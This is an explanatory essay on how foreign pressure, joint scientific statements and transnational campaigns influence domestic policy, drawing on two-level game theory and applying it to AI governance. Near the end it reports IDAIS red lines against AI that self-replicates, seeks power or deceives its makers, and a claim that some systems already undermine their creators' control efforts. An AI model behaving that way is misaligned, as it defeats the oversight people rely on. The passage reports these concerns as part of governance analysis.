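# How foreign governments, scientists and campaigns influence national debates on AI risk

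## How can events abroad change a country's politics at home?

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) happen mostly inside countries. Legislatures argue over whether developers should have to test their systems or report accidents, ministries write the rules, and companies, scientists and voters push for different policies. But outsiders also take part. A foreign government may propose a joint agreement, scientists from several countries may publish a warning together, or a campaign may spread from one capital to another. Political scientists have studied this kind of influence for decades in fields such as trade, arms control and economic policy. Much of their work starts from Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, which describes how bargaining between governments and bargaining inside them affect each other. Putnam thought it was clear that domestic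 politics and diplomacy each sometimes determine the other, so he asked when and how this happens.

Robert Putnam pictures a political leader as playing at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at the international table. Party and parliamentary figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the domestic one. The leader cannot leave either table, and a sensible move at one can be ruinous at the other. Models that treat each country as a single player leave out the domestic table. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses such a model, a two-country game, to study whether self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The paper acknowledges that a governing party that wants to keep the American presidency may make short-term choices that contradict the country's long-term interest.

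### The Bonn summit of 1978

The idea of the two tables came from a puzzle about a summit on 16 and 17 July 1978, when the leaders of Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in Bonn, the West German capital. Their economies were still weak after the first oil shock. The American government wanted West Germany and Japan to cut taxes or spend more, so that their growth would pull the others along like "locomotives". German and Japanese officials answered that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, complained about how much oil the United States imported. American price controls encouraged those imports by keeping domestic oil cheaper than oil on the world market.

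In their declaration, the G7 (1978) leaders traded these demands. The German delegation promised to propose to its legislature, by the end of August, extra measures worth up to one percent of gross national product. The American side promised to raise the price Americans paid for oil to the world level by the end of 1980. According to Putnam, the governments kept virtually all their promises, though the Americans were late. President Jimmy Carter decided only in April 1979 to lift oil price controls gradually, and his schedule brought prices to the world level by October 1981, safely after the presidential election.

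Putnam found that in each government a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was losing. In Bonn, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry favoured a stimulus, as did the trade unions, but they had little hope of beating the Finance Ministry, the smaller coalition party and the central bank. Schmidt privately favoured the policy, but he acted reluctant to the end and let others push him into it. In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its allies used American pressure as an argument against a powerful Ministry of Finance. One disgruntled finance official attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics"; a trade official guessed fifty-fifty. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign colleagues to press Washington harder about oil. In his closing remarks, archived by the American Presidency Project,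 Carter told the press that the United States had made its energy commitment partly "at the request of others".

The State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting* show the leaders considering audiences at home as they settled the wording of the declaration. Takeo Fukuda, the Japanese prime minister, had mentioned a growth target of 7 percent but did not want it in the declaration, because it would single Japan out and bring criticism there. Carter suggested a promise to do about 1.5 percentage points better than the year before. Fukuda objected that people would add this to the previous year's 5.4 percent and get almost 7 percent. A few minutes later he accepted Carter's phrase, and it went into the text.

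Putnam argued that without the agreement the governments would very probably not have adopted these policies, at least on that scale or so soon, though he conceded that this is hard to establish. Documents from the time give some reason for caution about the German half. Before the summit, Vance, Blumenthal and colleagues reported in *Memorandum to President Carter* that the 12 billion mark package under discussion in Bonn "seemed to include some water", meaning measures the Germans would have taken anyway. They also passed on an embassy telegram saying that poor economic figures for May and an internal German debate on tax cuts had made a large stimulus more likely, though far from certain. Foreign pressure therefore probably made the stimulus larger and brought it forward, but other pressures within Germany already favored one.

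Foreign pressure can succeed in changing a country's policy and still have bad results. The economist Frankel writes in *International Coordination* (2016) that the Germans came to regret what they had agreed to, because inflation turned out to be the problem of the late 1970s. Bayne and Putnam write in *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* that a more austere strategy prevailed after the second oil shock.

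### Two levels and the set of deals that can pass

Putnam built a general scheme from this case. He divides a negotiation into two stages for analysis. At Level I, government negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents at home discuss whether to accept it. In practice the stages overlap, since negotiators sound out their constituents beforehand, and the expectation of a defeat at home can end the talks.

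By ratification, Putnam means acceptance at home, which covers much more than a vote in parliament. A trade union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme has in effect rejected the loan agreement behind it, and Heldt and Mello, in *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis*, count public approval ratings as an informal kind of ratification. The idea also applies to countries that are not democracies. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the constitution, as people then read it, gave the military a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. This matters for applying the scheme to China, where ministries, companies and party bodies can hold up an agreement even though no opposition party sits in the legislature.

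His key term is the win-set, meaning all the possible Level I agreements that would win enough support at Level II in a simple yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes or no because both sides must accept the identical text. If one parliament amends it, the negotiators must negotiate again. An agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

Large win-sets therefore make agreement more likely but weaken a negotiator. One who could get almost any deal approved at home has no excuse to refuse a bad offer, while one who can point to a hostile senate drives a harder bargain. If the senate is too hostile, the two sides' win-sets no longer overlap and no agreement is possible. A government may also sign in good faith and then fail to deliver because its own legislature will not approve the deal. Putnam calls this involuntary defection and distinguishes it from deliberate cheating.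 For example, American negotiators promised in trade talks to abolish a customs rule known as the "American Selling Price", but Congress did not go along.

The size of a win-set depends partly on institutions. A treaty needs two-thirds of the United States Senate, so 34 senators out of 100 can block one. In the European Community of the 1980s, a change to farm policy needed the agreement of every member government in the Council of Ministers, and each government had to satisfy its own constituents first. Size also depends on how bad it would be to have no agreement, because voters at Level II compare a draft with having no treaty rather than with the treaty they would have liked best. A legislator who dislikes a draft on AI accidents will vote for it if she is more afraid that foreign developers will go on hiding theirs. If the lack of a treaty would do her constituents little harm, she can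 more easily vote no. For this reason, Putnam expected more self-sufficient countries, the United States above all, to have smaller win-sets, make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains.

Publicity can also shrink the set of international agreements that could win approval at home. When an issue becomes politically prominent, it draws in people who worry less about the consequences of having no agreement. Putnam thought this had happened with the Panama Canal treaties of the 1970s. Woodrow Wilson expected publicity to help in 1919, when he toured the United States to rally voters behind the Versailles Treaty, but the Senate rejected it.

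### Reverberation

People abroad can change which agreements pass at home by changing what constituents think or fear. Putnam calls this reverberation. International pressure tips the balance in a country's domestic politics, which in turn affects the negotiation. His best evidence comes from Dieter Hiss, the German official who prepared the Bonn summit for Schmidt. Hiss wrote afterwards that summits change national policy only so far as they shift public opinion and the attitudes of political groups. He thought such a shift was often enough when it provided "a bare majority for the previously stymied actions of a strong minority". In his view, no country acts against its own interests, but a summit can change how it defines them. Hiss had wanted the stimulus himself, so he is describing a victory for his own side and may be biased, but his account fits what Putnam found in Tokyo and Washington.

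One reason self-interested legislators or ministers might care what foreigners want is that countries depend on one another, so offending people they will need again harms their own interests in the long run. Putnam expected this motive to matter more in countries that depend more on others, and more to multinational companies and international banks than to constituents who never deal with foreigners.

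He also argued that because nobody at home is sure of the right policy on many international questions, a message from abroad can change minds, win over the undecided and encourage a discouraged minority. A German who reluctantly came to support coordinated expansion in 1978 explained that in the end "even the Bank for International Settlements", a cautious organisation of central bankers, had come out for it. A message is more persuasive when it comes from someone the listener expected to take the other side. Without persuading anybody, a foreign statement may also give a leader cover for a decision already made. One of Schmidt's aides privately described such an appeal to a summit communiqué as "not intellectually valid, but politically useful".

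Putnam expected persuasion from abroad, which he called reverberation, to be more likely between countries with close relations, and more frequent in economic negotiations than in political and military ones. Foreign pressure can also provoke a backlash that strengthens opponents of the policy it favours. Putnam thought this "negative reverberation" was more likely when the domestic audience sees the source as an adversary. He drew on cognitive balance theory, which holds that people try to keep their view of a proposal in line with their view of the person who makes it.

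If those expectations are right, Washington and Beijing should find it hard to influence each other's debates on AI, because they are rivals and both treat AI partly as a military technology. A message from an ally should have more influence, and so should one from a scientific body that neither government considers hostile.

Putnam believed that backlash is the rarer outcome because foreigners will hold back public pressure once they recognise that it does harm. This argument is weak, because a few pages earlier he reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics, and that most American officials did not understand the game Schmidt was playing. People who misread a foreign country that badly may not notice when their pressure is helping their opponents there.

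The political scientist Drezner made a broader complaint in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Institutions*, arguing that Putnam had left the whole mechanism by which foreigners change a domestic constituency's mind "underspecified". Drezner suggests that international organisations can lend a proposal legitimacy or supply expertise to people who lack it. An organisation of central bankers with a reputation for caution fits that description fairly well. Researchers have since tried to test Putnam's theory, but his article offers a vocabulary and some well-chosen cases, and does not predict when a foreign message will work.

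### Synergistic linkage

A foreign government can also change the result of a domestic vote without changing anyone's opinion on the question. Putnam asks his readers to imagine that most constituents oppose higher oil prices, but that some of this majority would accept them in return for more jobs in export industries. They cannot make that trade through domestic politics alone, because the jobs depend on growth in other countries, which no legislature can vote for. Their leader can negotiate for that growth at a summit. If the foreign governments promise to expand their economies, the leader can offer higher oil prices and more exports as a package, and some of the people who voted against higher prices alone may now accept them.

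Synergistic linkage adds an option that was previously beyond domestic control without changing anyone's preferences, whereas reverberation changes people's preferences or their beliefs about the consequences.

A linkage is synergistic only if foreign partners supply something that domestic politicians could not have arranged among themselves. Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators in exchange for votes on the Panama Canal treaties. This ordinary political favour does not count, because American politicians could have arranged it themselves.

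Carter's advisers reasoned along these lines before the Bonn summit. Vance and colleagues warned him that a stronger statement on energy would make the Senate more likely to pass, by a large majority, Robert Dole's amendment removing the president's power to impose fees on imported oil. They wondered, in a bracketed aside, whether senators would vote differently if Carter came home with "important growth and trade pledges". They also believed that both sides had to make commitments, because Schmidt had said he would take measures to expand the West German economy as part of a package deal.

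Who benefits from such a package matters much more than the total gain to the nation. A small trade concession can decide whether the agreement passes if it reaches the few legislators whose votes are in doubt, but even a large one is wasted if it pleases only those who already support the agreement. The leader's own supporters further limit the choice of deals. Putnam gives the example of a trade deal that helps Silicon Valley and hurts Aliquippa, a steel town in Pennsylvania. It suits a president who can win votes in northern California and has none to lose among steelworkers, but a president who depends on steelworkers would be reluctant to sign it, even if Congress would pass it.

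Putnam expected synergistic linkage to become more common as economies grew more dependent on each other. Drezner's complaint applies here too, since the article leaves unclear when issues can be joined. This question matters for AI because the American and Chinese governments included both trade and AI in their 2026 packages.

### Silent allies

Both mechanisms depend on someone in the other country's domestic politics wanting roughly what the foreign side wants. On some issues nobody does. In talks over dividing a limited supply of oil, for example, every constituent wants a bigger national share, and they disagree only about how far to risk a breakdown in the talks. On such issues, domestic disagreements mostly make a deal harder to reach.

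Other issues divide groups within each country, and a negotiator may then find what Putnam calls "silent allies" in the opponent's country. German unions could welcome foreign demands that their government spend more, and Italian bankers could welcome foreign demands for tighter monetary policy in Italy. Putnam calls this a transnational alignment, which can be tacit or explicit. It can also be called a transnational coalition, meaning groups in different countries that press their governments towards compatible policies, whether or not they have agreed to do so.

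He shows that a divided country can be easier to reach a deal with. Suppose there are two possible agreements, A and B. Of the country's constituents, 45 percent would accept A but prefer no agreement to B, and another 45 percent would accept B but prefer no agreement to A. The last 10 percent like B best but would take A over nothing. In a vote against no agreement, either deal would get 55 percent. Both are therefore in the win-set, and the foreign side can have whichever it prefers. Now suppose that 90 percent hold the first group's view and the other 10 percent still like B best but would accept A. A would win unanimously and B would get only 10 percent, so the united country can accept only A.

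Frankel, less optimistic about such divisions, observes that domestic factions typically disagree with each other about aims and how the economy works as much as they disagree with other countries. Blaming foreigners or a lack of international coordination may make it harder to settle the argument at home. A government that uses a summit to get its policy adopted has not necessarily won that argument, and German regret about the 1978 stimulus is consistent with this.

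The model omits direct contact between groups in different countries, which matters a good deal for scientists and campaigners. Its only formal link between the domestic and international levels is the chief negotiator, so these groups influence each other through their governments. Putnam knew this was a simplification. Farm lobbies in the European Community dealt with each other directly, and he thought ignoring such ties would be most misleading on issues with low political visibility and between governments that negotiate often. He left the strategic consequences of these ties to later work. He does describe negotiators who deal directly with domestic groups on the other side. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, met strong opposition in Italy to its demands for austerity. Its negotiator consulted the Italian unions and left-wing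 parties, then redrafted the proposal to focus on long-term investment while keeping the short-term demands. The Communists supported it at first, but a quarrel between the party's moderates and its doctrinaire wing ended their support.

Protest movements with branches in several countries and joint statements by researchers work through direct contact among domestic groups, usually without a draft treaty under negotiation. Calling the effect of a scientific report "reverberation" therefore stretches Putnam's term, but in a natural way, because his argument that messages from abroad can change minds when people are uncertain does not depend on a negotiation.

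### One hundred votes

A hypothetical example shows how the mechanisms differ. A legislature of 100 members is considering an agreement under which countries tell each other when an AI system causes serious harm. The agreement needs 51 votes to pass. At the start, 40 members support it, 50 oppose it and 10 are undecided, so it lies outside the win-set.

Suppose foreign scientists publish a report concluding that an accident hidden in one country is likely to recur in others. The report convinces all 10 undecided members and 2 of the opponents, so the agreement now has 40 + 10 + 2 = 52 votes. In this example of reverberation, the agreement enters the win-set with its text unchanged because the report changed how 12 members think about AI accidents.

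Now suppose that nobody reads the report, but the negotiator comes home with the same agreement plus a clause that opens the partner country's market to farm exports. Twelve opponents from farming districts vote yes, which again brings the total to 52, with 10 members still undecided. The 12 haven't changed their views on AI, and some may still consider the reporting rules a nuisance. Only the version with the farm clause is in the win-set, because the original would still get just 40 votes. This is synergistic linkage, and it requires more from the partner country than a report does, because the partner's own legislature has to accept the imports.

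The tally is the same in both cases, but in a separate vote the AI provisions would pass with 52 votes after the report and fail with 40 after the farm deal. If the partner later closes its market to farm goods, the farming members will have no reason to keep supporting the agreement, whereas the members whom the scientists persuaded would need a new argument about accidents to change their minds again. The clause also has to win over members who don't already support the agreement. The agreement starts 11 votes short, so a far richer export deal that pleased only the 40 existing supporters would add no votes.

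In a last variant, a rival government announces that it warmly supports the agreement. Six supporters drop out, leaving 34. They may still favour reporting accidents, but a yes vote now looks like a favour to the rival. This is negative reverberation, and it is hard to repair. Adding the farm clause would gain 12 votes, but the total of 46 would still be five short. A rival might therefore praise an agreement it wanted to defeat. If it wanted the agreement to pass, it would do better to keep quiet, which is the restraint Putnam expected of foreigners who understand the politics they are meddling in.

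## How can one tell whether foreign influence changed a policy?

In the hundred-vote example, only the foreign report or the farm clause changes, so the cause of each result is obvious. Real legislatures and ministries hear from foreigners while elections, accidents and lobbying go on at home, and the people involved have reasons to misreport what influenced them. A minister may blame Washington for an unpopular reform she wanted anyway, or give in to Washington and claim the idea was hers. Political scientists have compared foreign demands that succeeded with similar ones that failed, and have traced how a message travelled from one country to another. More recently, they have run survey experiments in which they randomly assign who hears the message.

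### Why some American demands on Japan worked

In the Structural Impediments Initiative talks of 1989 and 1990, American officials wanted Japan to change features of its domestic economy that they blamed for the trade imbalance. Schoppa (1993), in *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes*, compared their demands. The same delegation made all of them in the same months, and backed all of them with a 1988 American trade law that could lead to sanctions against unfair trading partners. The balance of power between the two countries therefore cannot explain why Japan gave way on some demands and not others.

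Japan promised to spend 430 trillion yen on public works over ten years, which Schoppa put at about 9 percent of national output. It also loosened a law that restricted large shops. The parliament ended the preferential treatment of urban farmland and strengthened a tax on idle plots, and the government added a national land tax that it had not promised. The Americans got vague promises on cartels, such as one to "continue to make efforts" to stop bid-rigging, and little on Japan's corporate groups, whose member companies favour one another in business.

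Schoppa concluded that foreign pressure works when a small circle has controlled a policy and people outside it already favour what the foreigners want. The talks between the United States and Japan drew in other ministries, the press and the public, and the circle lost control of the policy. He calls this participation expansion. Japan's law on large shops, for example, had let small retailers delay a new store for as long as seven or eight years, while the shoppers who would have gained from it had no organisation to represent them. He found that pressure also works when politicians already recognise a problem and the foreigners propose a remedy, which he calls alternative specification. Japanese politicians were already worried about land prices when the Americans proposed changing how Japan taxed land.

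Schoppa notes that participation expansion, unlike reverberation, gives weight to people who already agreed. A researcher who looks only for people who changed their minds will miss this effect.

His comparison is limited to demands on one country, an ally of the United States that sold a great deal to it. Latent support is also easy to find after a demand has succeeded, so the idea is useful only if somebody recorded that support beforehand. And American trade negotiators could threaten sanctions, which scientists and campaigners cannot do.

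Changing a law is also different from achieving its purpose. Japanese land prices fell steeply after the reforms, by 30 percent on some estimates, but Schoppa thought monetary policy probably did more than the new taxes to bring them down.

Other research suggests that lessons from Japan may not apply directly in China or the European Union. Kaarbo's *The domestic politics of international negotiations* (2001) reanalysed case studies of two-level games alongside data on each country's political institutions, and found that institutions change how these games work, sometimes in unexpected ways. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, collects eleven studies of negotiations on subjects from nuclear disarmament to trade. According to Schoppa, the book's conclusions suggest that negotiators who deliberately create domestic limits on what they can concede rarely get a better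 deal as a result. Only three of the nine main hypotheses in those conclusions concern when a negotiator's attempts to reshape domestic politics succeed.

### Who carries the message

The 1980s talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles show why it matters who is in contact with whom. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate with Moscow about such weapons. Large protests followed in the countries that were to host the missiles. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. A 1987 treaty abolished these missiles on both sides.

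Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, argued that Putnam's model fails to distinguish three kinds of international contact that work differently. In transgovernmental contacts, officials find allies among another government's officials. In transnational contacts, private groups work with private groups abroad. In cross-level contacts, officials in one country deal with private groups in another. He also added allied governments as a separate level, because West European governments were pressing Washington while it bargained with Moscow.

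Knopf interviewed 23 American officials for a wider project on arms control. Seventeen brought up the missile talks or European pressure without being asked, which is better evidence than a yes to a leading question. The officials he quotes spoke in 1989, about eight years after the zero option, so they may have remembered events as simpler than they were. He used the interviews to supplement published sources, and the memoirs of Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, also describe the European pressure.

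Knopf concluded that allied governments and European protesters together pushed Washington into offering the zero option. The political scientist Kjell Goldmann had argued that protesters influenced their own governments, which then influenced Washington. Knopf agreed, but he thought the protests also directly helped one side of the argument inside the American administration. The offer did not satisfy the protesters, and E. P. Thompson, a founder of the antinuclear campaign, answered it with "yes, but MORE".

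The evidence of influence is good for the American offer and weaker for the treaty six years later. The treaty also required a Soviet government willing to sign, and scholars have argued over whether Western firmness produced one. Weinberger complained that the Soviet Union had helped to organise the demonstrations. A government can use such a charge, fair or not, to discredit a movement at home.

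Emanuel Adler and Matthew Evangelista looked at experts instead of protesters. Adler studied an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and whose advice governments seek. In his account, American strategists and scientists worked out around 1960 how rivals could make nuclear war less likely by limiting certain weapons. Their ideas became American policy and then reached Soviet officials through meetings and negotiations. Evangelista traced contacts between Western and Soviet scientists and found that the Soviet system let few people reach the leadership, but an idea that did reach it could become policy quickly. A difficulty for both accounts is that Soviet leaders may have had their own reasons for adopting these policies, such as the cost of an arms race.

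### What citizens do with foreign criticism

Unlike case studies, experiments can show what would have happened without the foreign message. But they usually measure opinions, and a change of opinion may never affect a minister's decisions.

For *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked Americans in 2018 to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement on climate change and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent. Respondents then read that the government had done nothing, had cut emissions by 5 percent or had kept its promise. Half of them also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed. Among those who read about the 5 percent cut, the criticism lowered approval from 64 to 42 percent. It made almost no difference when the government had done nothing (17 percent against 16) or had kept its promise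 (73 against 70).

Tingley and Tomz explain this by ambivalence. Citizens already disliked a broken promise and liked a kept one, so foreigners could sway them only about a policy that was partly good. An apology from the American government reduced the 22-point loss to 8 points, while a defiant reply had little effect. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, contrary to Putnam's expectation that the source matters. Democrats reacted more strongly than Republicans.

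In China, the effect of foreign criticism depended on its source. In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China, another read the same words from a spokeswoman for the African Union, and a control group read nothing. Those who read the American criticism were about 6.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to agree that women's rights in China were not good enough, and about 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

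The effect vanished once respondents read another sentence saying that the government, not the Chinese people, was to blame. Gruffydd-Jones infers that people had been defending their nation rather than their rulers. That is plausible, but everyone who had read criticism also read the extra sentence at the end of the survey, so their annoyance may have worn off by then.

The Chinese government also has some control over which foreign criticism its citizens hear. Gruffydd-Jones found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported 228 of 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights between 1979 and 2011. It was more than twice as likely to report pressure from the United States as from other Western sources, and reported almost none from non-Western countries. In the four weeks after a clash between Beijing and Washington, it carried about five times as much American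 criticism as usual. In 2009, state media did not mention that Turkish ministers had used the word "genocide" about a crackdown in the Chinese city of Urumqi.

A later study, *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones 2026), suggests that such experiments overstate the backlash, because most of them force people to read a story they could ignore in ordinary life. In June 2021, Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read, one of them about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19. The survey then randomly assigned them either that criticism or an unrelated piece about monster films. About a third had wanted to read the criticism. They were less nationalist than the rest, and reading it had hardly any effect on them.

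The criticism raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 among respondents who had not wanted to read it. It barely changed their view of China's COVID-19 policy, and it made them 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into the early response, perhaps because they expected an inquiry to clear their country's name. Gruffydd-Jones concludes that criticism backfires when it is prominent enough to reach people who would rather avoid it, which gives a government that wants a backlash a reason to spread the criticism itself. The respondents came from an opt-in panel and were younger and better educated than the population, and even the control group had seen the critical headline.

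These results seem to conflict with *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (Hendrix and Wong 2013), which argues that autocracies are more sensitive to foreign shaming than democracies. Both can be right, because Hendrix and Wong study government behavior rather than public opinion. A government may release a prisoner to please foreigners while its citizens grow more satisfied with it. Public opinion is therefore an incomplete guide to foreign influence in China.

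Praise may work better than blame. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* describes an experiment on a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons, in which foreign praise raised support for joining and foreign shaming did not. A short search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied what respondents learn about another country's AI policy, but it could easily have missed one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares support for AI regulation in countries including Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, but doesn't show how people there would react to news from abroad. The existing experiments deal mostly with blame, whereas foreign scientists who warn about AI usually describe a shared danger, so the Chinese reaction to American criticism may not carry over to their warnings.

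### Testing a claim of influence

These studies suggest what to look for when somebody claims that foreigners changed a country's policy.

A foreign message can only have changed a policy if it came before officials decided on that policy. The order is easy to get wrong because officials often settle a policy months before they announce it, and a foreign government that knows what is coming may call for it shortly before the announcement to take the credit. A useful chronology also records what people at home wanted before the message arrived.

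The message must also have reached someone with a say in the decision, through a person or a document. Two Japanese land specialists, Noguchi and Hasegawa, worked with Americans who were preparing for the trade talks. Both then sat on the finance ministry subcommittee that, according to Schoppa, paved the way for the land tax reforms of 1991. They are identifiable links between the two sides, but ideas could have passed through them in both directions, and some of the American demands may have started as Japanese proposals.

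A foreign message can change a policy only if someone in the country uses it. Drezner points out that domestic politicians and officials use international organisations to get round their own opponents just as often as outsiders use them to press a country. Evidence of this use includes memos, speeches, committee minutes and votes that cite the foreign source. A citation alone is weak evidence of influence, since it may only justify a decision already made. It is stronger evidence if the person citing the source had been losing the argument before and won it afterwards.

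Even when a case passes these tests, something else may explain the change:

- **A shared shock.** Several countries change course because the same event alarmed them all. The first oil shock made energy an urgent matter in all the Bonn capitals without any of them having to persuade the others. A new AI model or a serious accident could do the same. Influence is more likely if the new policy copies details from a foreign proposal that the event itself would not suggest, or if countries that saw the event but never received the message did not change.
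- **Actors who already wanted the policy.** If they could have got it without help, foreigners changed nothing. The American side made promises in the talks with Japan too, on its budget deficit and on schools, but Schoppa found few among them that Washington was not already planning to carry out. If the domestic supporters were stuck, however, foreign pressure may have made the difference, and one has to show that they were stuck.
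- **A wish for status abroad.** A government may adopt a position because it wants to look responsible or to have a seat at the table, without anybody having changed their mind about the danger. One would then expect the new language to appear mainly in speeches to foreigners, with little change in what officials at home have to do.

Foreign influence counts as shown when the message came before the policy change, a known carrier brought it into the country, someone there used it, and no rival explanation fits as well. It counts as plausible when the message came first and there is good evidence of the carrier or the domestic use, but a rival explanation remains open. Otherwise, other causes explain the change better. These are judgements, and careful people could disagree about borderline cases.

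### Four grades of change

How far a country has moved also matters, because adding a phrase to a speech is much easier than passing a law. The scale below has four grades of movement, illustrated with the cases above.

| Grade | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Officials describe the problem or their aims differently | Japan's promise to "continue to make efforts" against bid-rigging |
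| Institutions | A government creates a body, or gives an existing one a new task, staff or money | Councils under Japan's trade ministry took over decisions on large shops from informal local ones |
| Negotiating position | A government offers or accepts something in international talks that it did not before | The American zero option of 1981 |
| Binding rules | A law or regulation changes what people must or may do | The loosening of Japan's law on large shops |

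The Japanese promise on bid-rigging barely earns the lowest grade, since a promise to "continue" requires nothing new. A country can reach the grades in any order, for example by changing its negotiating position without creating a new body. One reform can also fall under two grades, as the change to the shop law did. A wish for status can explain new language more easily than new rules, because language takes less effort to change. But a high grade is not evidence that foreigners caused the change, since countries pass most of their laws for domestic reasons.

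### The tests applied to Japan's shop law

The reform of the shop law passes the test of order because American pressure came before the change. Openings of large shops had fallen from 1,605 in the 1979 fiscal year to 499 in 1985 as the law's restrictions tightened. The United States raised the issue in the 1989 talks, the two governments issued their joint report in June 1990, and the changes to the law followed.

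The evidence is strongest on who conveyed the American message and who used it. S. Linn Williams, an American negotiator, later said that his side made sure Japan's Economic Planning Agency and Fair Trade Commission were on the Japanese team because it expected them to be sympathetic. It gave the planning agency's American counterpart equal rank in its own delegation so that the Japanese would have to do the same. After each official session, the American negotiators held press conferences at which they presented themselves as champions of the Japanese consumer. Japanese finance officials who wanted to concede less on public works had a new reason to urge the trade ministry to concede more on rules for shops. Trade ministry officials told Schoppa that they had long favoured looser rules but that the political power of small retailers had stopped them.

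That last piece of testimony is also the weakest part of the case, because it shows that the reformers did not need persuading. In 1988, before the talks began, the Economic Planning Agency had published proposals for a freer retail system, and in March of that year Keidanren, the main federation of big business, had criticised the existing one. Some people suspected that Japanese officials had arranged the American pressure themselves. Schoppa replies that even if one faction had invited the pressure, that faction could not have changed the law alone. The trade ministry had failed for years to get its way, which supports his argument.

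But the ministry also offered small retailers a large new subsidy programme for shopping districts, which it could have done without American pressure and which might have won their consent anyway. Officials facing angry shopkeepers also have good reason to tell an interviewer that the Americans left them no choice. The evidence makes it likely that American pressure brought the reform forward and shaped its terms. There is much less evidence on whether Japan would have kept the old law without that pressure, and for how long.

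## What do international scientific statements and researcher dialogues do?

Scientists who want governments to act on AI risk have no sanctions to threaten, so they can only persuade officials or give those who already agree something to cite. Some do this by meeting counterparts from rival countries in private, and others by writing reports that governments commission.

The private meetings are usually Track 2 dialogues, in which people from different countries discuss policy without representing their governments. Official talks are called Track 1. In *International AI safety dialogues*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) set out how to run Track 2 meetings on AI, drawing on earlier diplomacy of this kind. They hoped the meetings would help people with influence over AI understand its dangers better, and might make treaties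 easier to reach.

They argue in part that if developers in the United States and China each believe the other side ignores safety, each has a reason to ignore it too. A published summary showing that experts in both countries are worried would, they say, weaken that reason.

Guest and colleagues advised organisers to find funders who favour neither country and to meet somewhere neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland. They recommended that most participants have a technical background and that some come from third countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. They also recommended that participants not reveal who said what, treat the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation, and split into smaller groups when they get stuck. Heide, one of Guest's co-authors, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the best-known series of these meetings,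 so the advice comes partly from someone with an interest in the method.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

That series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Four scientists convened it. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The twenty signatories of its statement hoped to inform the British government's AI Safety Summit, which was about to begin. They called coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance "critical" to preventing unacceptable risks from the most advanced systems.

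The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, led to more specific proposals. The signatories called for "red lines" against developing AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They agreed the text on the first day and presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but does not name them or report what they did afterwards.

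In Venice in September 2024 the scientists declared AI safety a "global public good", something that benefits every country whoever pays for it. They said developers should have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines, according to the excerpt in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Countries could enforce this by refusing market access to developers who did not comply. On the second day, policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the scientists to discuss how to achieve this. The signatories also asked states to support AI safety institutes, according to a summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Britain and the United States had already set up such institutes, so this statement cannot have prompted them.

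The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They wanted governments to require safety tests before and after a system's release, and they wanted an international body to help verify that developers respect the red lines. Afterwards they again met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

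The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the statement in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would be able to carry out some kinds of cyberattack that previously only states could. They asked governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds above which a model must be tested before release, and to write this into "a legal compact". They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and for the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for biological dangers.

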